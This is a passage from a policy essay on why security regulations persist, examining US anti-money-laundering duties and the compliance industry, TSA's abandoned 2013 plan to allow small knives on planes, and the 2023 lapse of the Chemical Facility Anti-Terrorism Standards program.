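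Anti-money-laundering rules were not an obvious fit for their new purpose of fighting terrorism. The September 11 attackers brought $500,000 or less into the United States, and Halliday, Levi and Reuter, in *Why Do Transnational Legal Orders Persist?* (2020), doubt that any monitoring would have detected the money. They add that people are understandably reluctant to criticize anything that might plausibly help against terrorism. In Yandle's terms, the moral case had become so strong that those paying for the rule stopped opposing it.

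Financial institutions filed just over 60,000 suspicious-activity reports in 1996, 280,000 in 2002 and 3.6 million in 2022. Part of the increase came from new reporting requirements for businesses other than banks. Fines for missing guilty customers may also have encouraged banks to report too much. If, for illustration, a report costs $100 to prepare and missing a guilty customer brings a $1 million fine, a bank saves money by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being guilty. Judge and Kashyap say the available data cannot show how much of the growth came from such defensive reporting and how much from more fraud or better detection.

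### Who earns money from the duties

In 2012 the bank HSBC paid $1.9 billion for violating money-laundering rules and sanctions (bans on dealing with certain countries or people). Halliday, Levi and Reuter write that large fines like this one, along with the threat of prosecution, stimulated entire industries that advise banks and governments on compliance.

Consultancies review old transactions and redesign banks' controls. Some firms serve as monitors, outside experts whom a court or regulator requires a bank to accept after a violation. Software vendors sell systems that screen customers and flag payments. The Association of Certified Anti-Money Laundering Specialists trains its members and gives them a professional identity. The banks themselves probably employ the largest group of compliance workers. American Action Forum's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* (2019) cites a study by the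 Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby, in which the participating banks employed 14,000 people and spent $2.4 billion on this work.

The best official figures come from GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), which examined 11 banks of different sizes. GAO estimated that their spending on compliance in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. The two largest banks spent the most in dollars but only 0.5 and 0.7 percent of their operating expenses, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Estimates Bank Costs for AML/BSA Compliance* (2020). A small community bank spent 2.4 percent, and Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks* reports 4.9 percent for one large credit union.

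Vendors publish much larger totals. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and data, estimated that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. Halliday, Levi and Reuter warn that companies like LexisNexis have an interest in high estimates because they sell ways to reduce these costs.

The rules burden the largest banks less, so these banks might welcome them as a barrier to smaller rivals. Halliday, Levi and Reuter consider this possible and say large banks won't mind the costs as long as all banks bear them. But the sample has only 11 banks, and a community bank had the lowest share, 0.4 percent. Large banks have also paid for research critical of the system, which they would have little reason to do if they were content with it.

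### The Promontory dispute

A consultant who checks a bank for a regulator has to satisfy both the bank and the regulator. Around 2009 the British bank Standard Chartered hired Promontory Financial Group to search its past transactions for dealings with countries and organizations under American sanctions. Promontory presented its findings to the bank and to New York's financial regulator. Promontory's founder, Eugene Ludwig, had headed the federal agency that supervises national banks, and many of its staff were former senior regulators, according to Vedder Price's *Understanding the Promontory Agreement*. Vedder Price is a law firm that had referred clients to Promontory.

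The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) began investigating Promontory in September 2013. In its *Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015), NYDFS found that Promontory had failed to use independent judgment in some of its reports. Export Law Blog, which is critical of the regulator, says Promontory had apparently changed some of the wording at the request of Standard Chartered's outside lawyers.

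NYDFS then announced that it would deny Promontory access to confidential supervisory information (Shearman & Sterling's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Report on Investigation* (2015)). This threatened the firm's business because consultants need such information for much of their work with banks. Promontory called the report "regulatory overreach" (Zagaris 2016) but settled 15 days after it appeared. The firm agreed to pay $15 million and, for six months, to take on no new work that required the information (Fox Business' *NY state bank regulator, consultant Promontory reach settlement agreement* (2015)).

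Promontory depended on the bank for its fee and on the regulator for access to its market. A bank wants a mild report, and its lawyers can ask for changes to each draft before the regulator sees the final version. Some of those changes may correct mistakes, and the settlement ended the dispute before a court could examine the findings. Even so, the regulator took years to investigate reports it had been relying on. It then punished the consultant but did not ask for less consulting, so the affair did little to reduce demand for the industry's services.

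### How much criminal money the system catches

Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, made one of the harshest estimates of what this work achieves. Pol (2020) concluded in *Anti-money laundering* that the policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his rough arithmetic. Criminals make an estimated $3 trillion a year, and authorities intercept about $3 billion of it, or 0.1 percent. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, about a hundred times what authorities recover.

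Pol used the share of money recovered because governments had never set measurable targets for reducing crime. He considers it a useful substitute, according to ACC Docket's *"Almost Completely Ineffective" Money Laundering Regulations*. He also admitted that the data were poorly validated and that his findings "cannot be definitive".

The $3 trillion figure is the least reliable. Halliday, Levi and Reuter say nobody has a reliable measure of how much dirty money exists. If the true figure were $1.5 trillion, the share recovered would double to 0.2 percent, matching the United Nations' 2011 estimate. The highest estimate Judge and Kashyap found was 1.1 percent, from the European police agency Europol. By any of these estimates, the system seizes little of the money. The cost figure is uncertain too, and Pol's references include surveys by LexisNexis.

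The more serious objection is that a recovery rate leaves out deterrence. Suppose criminals make $100 million and police seize 1 percent of it, or $1 million. New rules then deter half the criminals, and police seize $500,000 of the remaining $50 million. The rate is still 1 percent and the amount seized has fallen, even though crime has halved. Judge and Kashyap make this point about seizures in general, and have no doubt that the American system deters some crime.

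There is little direct evidence that anti-money-laundering rules deter laundering. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) reviews the research and finds no sign that laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. It does find that the system helps police build cases against criminal enterprises.

In a GAO survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, more than 72 percent of staff said they had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The Bank Policy Institute, by contrast, found that only 4 percent of suspicious-activity reports led to any follow-up by law enforcement. Both figures could be right, because with millions of reports to search, most investigators can find something useful even if they never need most of the reports. This is a good reason to keep some reporting, but a much weaker reason to keep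 the current volume.

Nazzari and Reuter also found almost no discussion of substantial reform, despite a consensus that the system works poorly. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) asks whether the reason might be that the rules protect large banks from new competitors. The history of a newer rule that large banks openly supported gives some idea of how much their support helps.

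### The registry of company owners

A criminal can hide behind a company if nobody knows who owns it. In 2016 FinCEN told banks that when certain companies opened accounts, they had to identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. That year the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, called the lack of timely ownership information a major gap in the American system. The Panama Papers, documents leaked from a Panamanian law firm, showed how often people used shell companies to evade tax.

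The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report their owners directly to a FinCEN registry. Banks backed the act to shed some of the burden of checking owners. Police groups wanted quicker investigations, and transparency campaigners wanted to end anonymous companies. The coalition resembled Yandle's pairing of bootleggers and Baptists, although the banks hoped to save money rather than earn it. Congress passed the act as part of a large defense bill, which President Trump vetoed for other reasons. Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021.

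Opposition to the Corporate Transparency Act came from the companies that had to report, about 32 million by FinCEN's estimate. The National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business lobby, joined a lawsuit in Texas, where a judge blocked the act nationwide in December 2024. National Law Review's *The End of the Corporate Transparency Act Regime for Domestic Companies* describes a series of injunctions and stays, after which FinCEN said the requirement would go ahead in full.

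By then Trump was president again, and his Treasury soon reversed its policy. On March 21, 2025, FinCEN exempted every domestic company. Wiley Rein's *FinCEN Guts Corporate Transparency Act* reports that just under 12,000 companies, all foreign, still had to report. Mayer Brown's *End of the Road* (2025) puts the reduction in the number of reporting companies at more than 99.9 percent.

The coalition had helped win a law that two-thirds of each house of Congress supported over a veto, but Congress did not vote on the 2025 change. FinCEN made it through an interim final rule and asked for public comments only after adopting it, as Greenberg Traurig's *CTA Update* (2025) explains. The Treasury wanted to relieve small businesses of the burden, and those businesses had an organized lobby and recent successes in court.

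The banks also had less to lose than their support for the act might suggest. FinCEN had not yet excused them from doing their own ownership checks, so they lost only the savings they had hoped for. Vendors that sell ownership data to banks may even have benefited, because banks still had to do those checks. Like the recent rules that Dudley saw agencies remove, the duty to report was so new that few people had built a career on it.

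### The proposal to relax bank duties

The government is now reconsidering the banks' older duties as well. FinCEN proposed new rules for compliance programs in 2024, but the industry criticized them and FinCEN never adopted them, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to seek changes to the whole framework (Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026)), and FinCEN issued a new proposal a year later.

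FinCEN (2026) says its proposed reform of anti-money-laundering rules would let banks shift effort from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. The proposal would also make punishment less likely, because regulators would generally take significant enforcement action only when a bank had failed to set up a compliance program or had serious or systemic failures in running one. Bank supervisors would also have to consult FinCEN before taking such action (Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Reform of AML/CFT Regulations with Bank Regulators Making Coordinated Proposals* (2026)). Three other agencies that oversee banks and credit unions proposed matching rules. The Federal Reserve did not join them (Mondaq's *Modernizing AML/CFT* (2026)).

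Compliance firms could lose business if banks had less reason to fear fines, but banks would still need independent tests of their programs, and many would need help redesigning them. That may be why K2 Integrity, a consultancy that advises banks on these rules, reacted calmly. It called the proposal "a small but meaningful step" and said its success would depend partly on consistent supervision and clearer standards of effectiveness. The firm published this as commentary, not as a formal objection to FinCEN.

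The banks' position is clearer. They want lighter duties and fewer penalties, though not necessarily an end to all duties. They had complained about the 2024 version, and Bessent presented the new one as relief from "red tape".

### Applying the four questions to banks and their advisers

Monitors, specialist consultants, vendors of screening software and many bank employees depend on anti-money-laundering rules for their income. The rules are an expense for the banks themselves, although small competitors may pay proportionally more.

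There is less evidence that these groups acted to keep the rule. Banks campaigned for the ownership registry and for changes to their own duties. Consultants and vendors can regularly raise their views through their clients, because financial institutions and their trade groups sit with police and regulators on an advisory group that Congress created in 1992. This gives them an opportunity to influence the rules but doesn't show that they used it. Halliday, Levi and Reuter do not list lobbying by the compliance industry in their summary of why the system persists.

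Anti-money-laundering rules have strong moral allies. Police use the reports that banks file, and anti-corruption groups rely on the system to follow stolen public money across borders. Both groups would have reason to support the rules even if consultants earned nothing from them.

Researchers had raised serious doubts about the value of banks' anti-money-laundering duties by the 1990s. The duties have survived, but the compliance industry doesn't appear to be the main reason. Halliday, Levi and Reuter give more weight to the fear of terrorism, the system's usefulness in American foreign policy and the weakness of the people it harms, such as migrants whose banks stop handling transfers to their families. Officials also have careers in the system. Judge and Kashyap observe that the government representatives who evaluate it internationally are often deeply involved in it.

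The ownership registry had similar moral allies and the support of the banks, yet it lost nearly all its coverage before anyone showed that anonymous companies had become less dangerous. One difference is that banks had spent decades building staff and software around their older duties, while the registry had hardly begun. The registry also placed a visible new duty on millions of business owners, whereas the older duties reach bank customers as charges and delays that they seldom trace to the law.

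## Airport screening and the failed plan to allow small knives

Airport screening is more visible to the public than a bank's money-laundering checks, because travelers go through it every time they fly. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sets and enforces the screening rules. Congress created the agency after September 11, 2001, when hijackers armed with small blades took over four airliners. In March 2013, TSA announced that it would soon let passengers carry small pocketknives again, but it dropped the plan three months later, before the change took effect.

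Most of the groups that fought the plan had little money at stake. The knife makers, who hoped to profit from it, had lobbied for it.

### Why TSA wanted to allow small knives

John Pistole, who headed TSA, gave his reasons for the plan at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *TSA's Efforts to Advance Risk-Based Security* (2013). He argued that a small pocketknife could no longer bring down an aircraft because airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors, thousands of pilots carried guns, the government checked passengers against watch lists, and passengers had shown they would fight back. He worried instead about bombs with no metal parts, like the one a passenger hid in his underwear on Christmas Day 2009.

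Pistole could also point to experience abroad. In August 2010 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, changed its standards to allow blades of up to 6 centimeters (2.36 inches). More than 5 billion passengers outside the United States had since flown under that standard, and he knew of no incident involving such a knife. TSA had permitted scissors with blades of up to 4 inches since December 2005, also without a reported attack.

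Screeners were finding about 2,000 small knives a day, and each took two or three minutes to deal with. That is 67 to 100 hours of work a day, or at most about a dozen eight-hour shifts, in a workforce of 45,000. Because the change would save so little time, the case for it depended mainly on Pistole's belief that screeners who weren't looking for knives would be better at spotting bombs.

TSA never tested whether allowing small knives would help screeners find bombs, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2015). TSA cited a study of how screeners' success varies with what they look for, but the study did not ask them to tell permitted knives from forbidden ones, as the new rule would have. GAO interviewed a nonrepresentative sample of 35 screeners and supervisors at six airports, and 25 of them did not expect the change to help them find bombs. Some said they couldn't judge the exact size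 of a knife on an X-ray and would have to open the bag to measure it.

GAO also reported that TSA's own assessment rated small knives a high risk for certain attacks on passengers and crew, although the agency had concluded that a knife was unlikely to destroy an aircraft.

### Who objected

The plan would have allowed folding knives with blades no longer than 2.36 inches and no wider than half an inch, but not knives with locking blades or molded grips. Passengers could also have brought toy bats, hockey sticks and up to two golf clubs. The change was due to begin on April 25.

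Flight attendants publicly opposed the plan 38 minutes after it was announced, a union officer said in Associations Now's *Flight Attendants vs. Knives* (2013). Their coalition of unions represented 90,000 people. Veda Shook, president of the Association of Flight Attendants, described a 2007 flight when a man ran toward the cockpit shouting that everyone would die. One flight attendant blocked him with her body while another ran to help. Shook feared that a knife would make such a fight deadly, and she called it callous to accept casualties in the cabin as long as the cockpit door held.

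Delta expected the plan to do little to shorten lines, though airlines might have welcomed shorter ones. It conceded that small knives might not make a catastrophic attack more likely, but its crews dealt with several hundred cases of serious misconduct a year, and it believed knives would make them worse. In one case, a passenger broke his plastic restraints and used them to cut a flight attendant's face. Delta had supported TSA's other efforts to focus on high-risk passengers, so it was not against relaxing rules in general.

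Screeners worried about arguments at the checkpoint. David Borer, general counsel of their union, the American Federation of Government Employees, predicted that passengers would open their knives to prove the blades were short enough. It is hard to tell whether the change would have helped or hurt the union financially. TSA expected it to lower personnel costs, which could have threatened jobs, but the union expected longer lines, which would have meant more work. The union also resented learning of the decision only minutes before the public did.

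Pilots were divided. The Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations opposed allowing any knives in the cabin. The Air Line Pilots Association took no formal position and at first noted that the change would bring American rules closer to international ones. Pilots work behind a reinforced cockpit door, which may explain why some worried less than flight attendants did.

Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that nobody had attacked an American flight with a sharp object since 2001, and said that number could only get worse. But this argument would rule out lifting any ban that had coincided with a good record, including the scissors ban, which TSA had already lifted safely. Swalwell later suggested a more useful compromise, letting only travelers TSA had already vetted carry the knives at first to see what happened.

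The knife makers wanted the ban relaxed. Their trade association, the American Knife and Tool Institute, said in *TSA Will Permit Pocket Knives Back on Passenger Planes* (2013) that it had been "instrumental" in the change. It had complained to TSA in 2005 that the ban hurt the industry, and its leaders met Homeland Security officials in September 2012. Swiss Army and Leatherman had lobbied members of Congress. Pistole denied that the industry's views influenced him, but the association quoted an unnamed TSA adviser who called the 2012 meeting "invaluable".

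### How the plan collapsed

TSA had met with the knife makers but did not consult its main advisory committee on aviation security, which included airline and crew representatives. Pistole said he had told Shook about the plan in a phone call in November 2012. She remembered him calling to thank her for supporting TSA at a hearing and casually mentioning a review of the list of banned items.

More than 130 House members asked Pistole in March to abandon the change. In April, two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon. On April 22, three days before the rule was to take effect, TSA finally briefed its advisory committee and postponed the change. In May, 145 House members signed a letter supporting the ban, according to New Jersey 101.5's *TSA Drops Plan to Allow Small Knives on Planes*. The American Knife and Tool Institute's *TSA Will Now NOT Allow Knives* (2013) describes a legal challenge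 filed that month by nine groups, including crew unions, the screeners' union and a passengers' organization.

Pistole withdrew the plan on June 5, the same day Representatives Michael Grimm and Edward Markey were hoping to attach a knife ban to a Homeland Security funding bill. Union representatives believed pressure from these and other members of Congress had changed his mind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TSA to continue prohibiting carry-on pocket knives on planes*.

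The campaign was probably a major cause of the withdrawal. GAO concluded that strong opposition from groups such as the flight attendants contributed to it. But Associations Now attributes the April delay partly to the Boston bombing, and Pistole may have feared being blamed if a passenger used a newly permitted knife to hurt someone. The travel news site Skift (2013) wrote that TSA had mishandled its message and lost an argument it should have won easily.

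TSA's 2005 decision to allow scissors is a rough comparison. Some industry representatives also warned then that sharp objects would endanger crews, and Congress called TSA's head to testify, but the agency kept the change. By 2013 the opponents had lawyers and the support of several airlines, and they held demonstrations at airports. Small blades also had a connection with September 11 that scissors lacked, so better organization may not fully explain why the opponents succeeded in 2013.

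### Bootleggers, Baptists or people at risk

Flight attendants did not need a financial motive to organize. Suppose a passenger takes 4 flights a year and a flight attendant works 400. The flight attendant is 100 times as likely to be aboard when someone pulls a knife, and is also expected to step in. This concentrates the risk on a small group, much as a protective rule concentrates profits on a few firms.

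Flight attendants were closer to Baptists in Yandle's sense, since they spoke of passengers' safety and of colleagues killed on September 11, but they also had their own safety to protect. They were not bootleggers, because the ban did not raise their pay. They had repeatedly asked for mandatory self-defense training, which suggests that their fear of attack was real. After their victory, aviation workers seemed to want further safety changes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *TSA relents, re-bans knives on airplanes* (2013).

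Flight attendants were mainly people still at risk, rather than bootleggers keeping the ban for profit after the threat had faded. TSA considered the danger to the aircraft much smaller, but its own assessment still rated some dangers to the crew as high. The dispute was largely about whether TSA should protect people in the cabin from ordinary violence as well as protect the aircraft from terrorists. Pistole did not think that preventing disturbances by drunk passengers was part of TSA's mission. Borer replied that the law creating the agency also covered the safety of the people who work on aircraft.

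The ban may still have been a poor use of screeners' time. A violent passenger could already bring 4-inch scissors or break a wine bottle. Defense Media Network, which criticized the unions, pointed out that flights had arrived from abroad with penknives on board every day for years without a security incident. Borer countered that passengers in other countries had attacked flight attendants with knives as recently as 2011, but he gave no details of the knives. The evidence suggests that allowing small knives would have added little danger, though nobody had shown that the benefit would be any larger.

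### Scanner makers and Michael Chertoff

Some airport security companies fit Yandle's description of bootleggers more closely. Rapiscan Systems made body scanners that used X-rays to look for objects under clothing. The Department of Homeland Security bought its first five in 2005, while Michael Chertoff was its secretary, according to the Huffington Post's *Fear Pays*. Chertoff later founded a consulting firm, the Chertoff Group, and Rapiscan became a client.

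The underwear bomber of December 2009 carried a device with no metal parts, so a metal detector could not find it. In the following days Chertoff, a former Homeland Security chief, gave dozens of interviews urging the government to buy more body scanners. Kindy (2010), in *Ex-Homeland Security chief head said to abuse public trust*, reported that he made little mention of his client Rapiscan, a scanner manufacturer. A note under Chertoff's article in the Washington Post did say that his firm's clients included a scanner manufacturer, but it did not name Rapiscan (Boing Boing, 2010).

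Chertoff had promoted the scanners while in office, before his firm existed, so the consulting work does not explain why he first supported them, but it gave him a financial reason to keep arguing for them. This resembles Yandle and Smith's covert pattern, in which the bootlegger makes the moral argument.

Chertoff's opinion may have carried weight in Congress. Representative Jason Chaffetz had written a bill to limit full-body scanners to a backup role, which passed the House but stalled in the Senate. Chaffetz partly blamed the attempted bombing, but he also said that people routinely cited Chertoff's views to him, according to Newser's *Scanner Firms Doubled Lobby Spending Over 5 Years*. The scanner companies had lobbied on about two dozen bills, including Chaffetz's.

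The ACLU cited March 2010 GAO testimony that the scanners might not have detected the bomb used in the attack. GAO estimated that staffing the scanners could cost up to $2.4 billion over their working life and recommended a cost-benefit study, which TSA had not done.

Rapiscan spent as much as $271,500 a year on lobbying but lost its contract in 2013 because it failed to deliver software to protect passengers' privacy, according to The Intercept's *TSA Body Scanner Lobbyist Takes Congressional Job* (2015). TSA removed the company's machines but continued to scan passengers with a competitor's. A supplier can thus help create demand for a security measure and still lose the business while the measure continues. In May 2015, after the contract had ended, one of Rapiscan's lobbyists took a job with the House subcommittee that oversees TSA's budget.

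### Shoes, liquids and faster lanes

The Department of Homeland Security ended compulsory shoe removal in July 2025. The rule was a response to a man's attempt in December 2001 to set off a bomb hidden in his shoe. The department said that newer technology and other layers of security had made the rule unnecessary. By that account, other protections had replaced it, whereas the knife plan openly left flight attendants with a risk.

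The change mainly helped passengers in ordinary lanes. Since 2011, members of PreCheck, a TSA program for travelers who agree to a background check, had been able to keep their shoes on and leave laptops and small containers of liquid in their bags. Some travelers were willing to pay for these benefits. In late 2012, 41 percent of people who signed up for Global Entry, a $100 border program that included PreCheck, wanted only the PreCheck benefits.

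Pistole told the House Committee on Homeland Security in 2013 that TSA was inviting private companies to vet new PreCheck members, who would pay for the service. A company that earns a fee from each new member has a motive to defend rules that make ordinary lanes slow and inconvenient. If everyone can keep their shoes on, for example, membership is worth a little less, though members still save time in other ways. Establishing whether any of these companies tried to save the shoe rule would require lobbying disclosures.

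The liquids limit was still in force when the shoe rule ended. TSA banned all liquids, gels and aerosols from carry-on bags in 2006, after British authorities uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. Later that year it allowed containers of up to 3.4 ounces if they fit in a one-quart clear plastic bag. In 2013, Representative Bennie Thompson complained that Americans could not understand why they would be allowed to carry a knife but not a regular bottle of shampoo. The reason was that a bottle can hold liquid explosives, one of the threats on which Pistole wanted screeners to concentrate.

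Businesses have interests on both sides of the liquids limit. Shops beyond the checkpoint can sell more drinks while the limit is in place. But scanner makers will not always defend the most restrictive rule, because a company whose machines can reliably tell water from explosives would gain if the government bought them so it could lift the limit.

### The four questions at the checkpoint

Flight attendants' income did not depend on the knife ban. Screeners' jobs depend on airport screening as a whole, but searching for small knives was a tiny part of their work. Rapiscan's scanner sales depended directly on TSA's decision to use the machines.

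The unions clearly acted to keep the ban on small knives, through Congress, the press and a legal challenge. Scanner makers also lobbied, mainly to win and protect sales.

The unions' moral allies included relatives of flight attendants killed on September 11, who wrote to TSA to protest. But TSA told GAO that the group Families of September 11 had supported the change. Shook disputed TSA's claims about whom it had informed.

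The knife ban outlasted a fall in the assessed threat largely because of its defenders, and the evidence for this is better than in the auditing or banking cases. TSA had set a date for allowing small knives and trained its staff before it gave way. But the threat had fallen only for the aircraft, and the ban's most active defenders were the people for whom it had not fallen. The case supports the idea that an organized constituency can keep a security rule in place, though this one did not need bootleggers.

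## Chemical companies and the security program that lapsed in 2023

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program would end on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it. Its supporters therefore needed Congress to act, whereas the flight attendants who saved the knife ban had to stop TSA from changing a rule. The companies CFATS regulated and almost every member of the House of Representatives wanted to keep the program, but it ended in July 2023 after one senator objected.

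### How the program worked

Terrorists could use some common industrial chemicals to poison a neighborhood or build a bomb. In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate security at the sites where an attack would do the most harm, and in 2007 the department set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran the program.

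According to GAO's September 2026 report *Chemical Security*, the department listed more than 300 chemicals that attackers might release, steal or sabotage. A site that held more than a set amount of any listed chemical had to report it. Officials then decided whether the site was high-risk, based mainly on the amount and concentration of the chemical. In 2023, about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals, or 7 percent, were classed as high-risk.

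Officials sorted these sites into four tiers. In 2019, about 240 sites were in the top two tiers and more than 3,000 were in the lower two, according to *Written Testimony by Scott Whelchel on behalf of the American Chemistry Council* (Whelchel, 2019). Whelchel was the chief security officer of the chemical company Dow.

Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards for areas such as fences, access to buildings and cybersecurity. The standards set goals and each company chose how to meet them, so one site might hire guards while another installed cameras and alarms. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order a site to correct its failings.

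The plan also had to cover background checks on employees and on visitors who entered restricted areas without an escort. Companies cannot search the government's terrorist watchlist themselves, so CFATS let them send names to the department for that check or rely on another federal program that had already vetted the person. The watchlist checks began at the riskiest sites in December 2015 and began expanding to the rest in July 2019.

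### Why companies wanted to keep it

Companies often defend rules they have already paid to comply with, as Dudley observed. The American Chemistry Council (2019), which represents the major producers, told a Senate committee that its members had spent more than $17 billion on security since 2001. Three months later, Whelchel told a House committee $23 billion, a figure that also covered transport and cybersecurity. However, this money went into the council's own security code, which it made compulsory for members years before CFATS existed. Members would have had to follow the code whether or not Congress renewed the program, so the spending is weak evidence that they stood to lose from its end.

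The code does help explain another motive. The council told the senators that CFATS "levels the playing field". Suppose two companies each sell $20 million of chemicals a year. One belongs to the council and spends $200,000 a year on guards and alarms, while the other doesn't belong and spends nothing. The second company can charge 1 percent less and earn the same profit. A law that makes both pay removes that advantage and also protects people who live near the second company. Some DNA synthesis companies also ask for equal burdens.

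A rule that applies equally to all companies can still favor big ones, as the earlier example of compliance costs showed, and critics suspected that this was why the industry liked CFATS. But the National Association of Chemical Distributors, most of whose members are small regional businesses, also said it wanted a long renewal, in a statement printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Industry Views of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (2018). Its members also had to follow a private security code, so they had the same reason to want companies outside the association to pay for security.

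Some associations sought more than equal treatment. The American Chemistry Council asked the department to give regulatory recognition to companies in programs like its own, and SOCMA, which represents makers of specialty chemicals, did the same for its members' program. Recognition would have made membership more valuable, which is the kind of detail Yandle expected bootleggers to care about. But the council also claimed that companies in such programs perform better than others.

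Companies said much more about the watchlist after they lost access to it. In 2019 the council supported compulsory vetting at the riskiest sites, but said that at lower-risk sites the benefit was "simply not worth the cost". It worried about collecting personal data on tens of thousands of workers and wanted vetting at those sites to be optional. By 2026 all six companies and all three trade associations that GAO interviewed, including the council, called the loss of vetting their biggest security problem. These positions are compatible, since a company can value vetting without wanting it required at every site. But the later statements probably exaggerate how much the industry wanted vetting before the program lapsed.

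Companies also valued the inspectors as contacts. One company told GAO that when an illegal campfire spread to its fence, its CISA contact brought together the police, the fire department, social services and the railroad that owned the land next door.

The companies' remaining motive was fear of worse regulation. The council urged Congress to keep safety and environmental duties out of the program, and Whelchel wanted labor requirements kept out too. *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (Greenwood, 2024) reports that after the lapse, trade groups worried that each state would write its own rules or that Congress would give the job to another agency. A Nebraska state senator had just introduced a bill requiring certain sites there to meet the federal standards. A company with plants in ten states would rather follow a federal rule it already knows than learn a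 new one for each state.

### Critics who wanted more and critics who wanted less

Unions supported the program but wanted changes to it. Safety+Health's *Stakeholders weigh in on chemical facility security bill* describes a hearing on an earlier renewal bill, where industry and labor both backed an extension but could not agree on changes. A United Steelworkers witness asked for some.

Environmental groups and unions had long argued that the surest way to protect a plant's neighbors is to store less of a dangerous chemical or replace it with a safer one, because this limits the harm if security fails. CFATS did not require these changes, but it gave companies some incentive to make them, because a site that cut its stock could drop out of the high-risk group. The law also excluded whole categories of sites, including public water systems and many port facilities.

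Other critics doubted that the program worked at all. A Republican congressman complained in The Washington Times (2012) that officials had approved none of more than 4,000 security plans by the end of 2011. Officials ran the program better after that. The Institute of Makers of Explosives, whose members another federal agency also regulates, gave the program a "B" in 2018 but still objected to duplicate rules.

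In 2021, GAO compared CFATS with eight other federal chemical security programs and found that six had some duplicate requirements for certain sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). It also found that excluding some sites might leave gaps in security. These findings support removing the duplicate rules and perhaps covering more sites, but they are a poor argument for ending the program.

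CISA made the case for its own program in HSToday's *CFATS Expiration*. It had been inspecting about 160 sites a month, and more than a third of the inspections found security gaps. It also claimed that CFATS had improved security at high-risk sites by an average of nearly 60 percent. These figures don't measure how many attacks the program prevented.

The watchlist checks are easier to judge. The department told GAO that it had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, or roughly one in 38,000. The checks cost the government about $500,000 a year for eight years, a total of about $4 million, or $300,000 per match, not counting what companies spent on collecting names. Being on the list does not mean that someone was planning an attack, but if even one of the 13 was, $4 million is little to spend given the harm a large release of poison gas could do.

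### One objection in the Senate

CFATS had always been temporary. Congress first authorized it for three years, then kept it going through short-term funding laws until it passed a four-year authorization in 2014. In 2019, Congress extended the program for 15 months. The next renewal, for three years, became law a day before the program was due to expire (HSToday's *Three-Year CFATS Reauthorization Signed Just Before DHS Program Was Set to Expire*).

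The deadline to renew the program in 2023 was July 27. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, had introduced a five-year renewal with one other Democrat and two Republicans. On July 25 the House passed a two-year extension by 409 votes to 1. The next day Peters asked the Senate to pass the House bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects.

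The debate appears in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023). Peters named supporters of the bill, including Dow, BASF and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which has spent years fighting the auditor attestation requirement. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, replied that companies had protected their plants before 2001 to protect their investments and because their insurers demanded it. He said that large companies often like regulation because it keeps out new competitors, and he complained that the committee had not held a hearing on whether CFATS worked.

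A weakness in Paul's insurance argument is that an insurer cares about the losses it would have to pay for, and a company's policy may cover much less than the harm a toxic cloud could do to a city. The gap is even clearer with stolen chemicals, because the company loses only their price, while the victims of a bomb made from them may be hundreds of miles away. His point about competitors is almost exactly Yandle's theory, but he offered no evidence that CFATS had kept any company out of the market.

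Paul then offered to let the program continue if the Senate attached his Duplication Scoring Act, which would require checking every new bill for overlap with existing programs. Peters said that several committees had concerns about the act and that it had nothing to do with chemical plants. Each senator objected to the other's version.

Paul could have sent the House bill to the president that day by withdrawing his objection. If Peters had accepted the deal, the House would still have had to pass the amended bill, with the deadline a day away. Senate leaders could have scheduled an ordinary vote on the House bill, which Paul would almost certainly have lost, but that can take days of debate. The senators left for a break of more than a month without a deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*.

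### After the lapse

When the program lapsed in 2023, CISA stopped inspections, enforcement and watchlist checks. Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced* reported that security experts expected Congress to renew the program that autumn. Congress kept paying the staff, who moved to other chemical security work.

The trade associations kept trying to restore CFATS. The distributors' association, now called the Alliance for Chemical Distribution, told 3E, a chemical compliance company, that it had worked with Representative Laurel Lee on an amendment to do so through a defense bill. In September 2024 the alliance and the American Chemistry Council met homeland security officials and again called for renewal (American Chemistry Council's *ACC, ACD Underscore Value of CFATS Program* (2024)). Paul became chairman of the Senate's homeland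 security committee in January 2025, which gave him more power over any new bill. The program was still lapsed in late 2026, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

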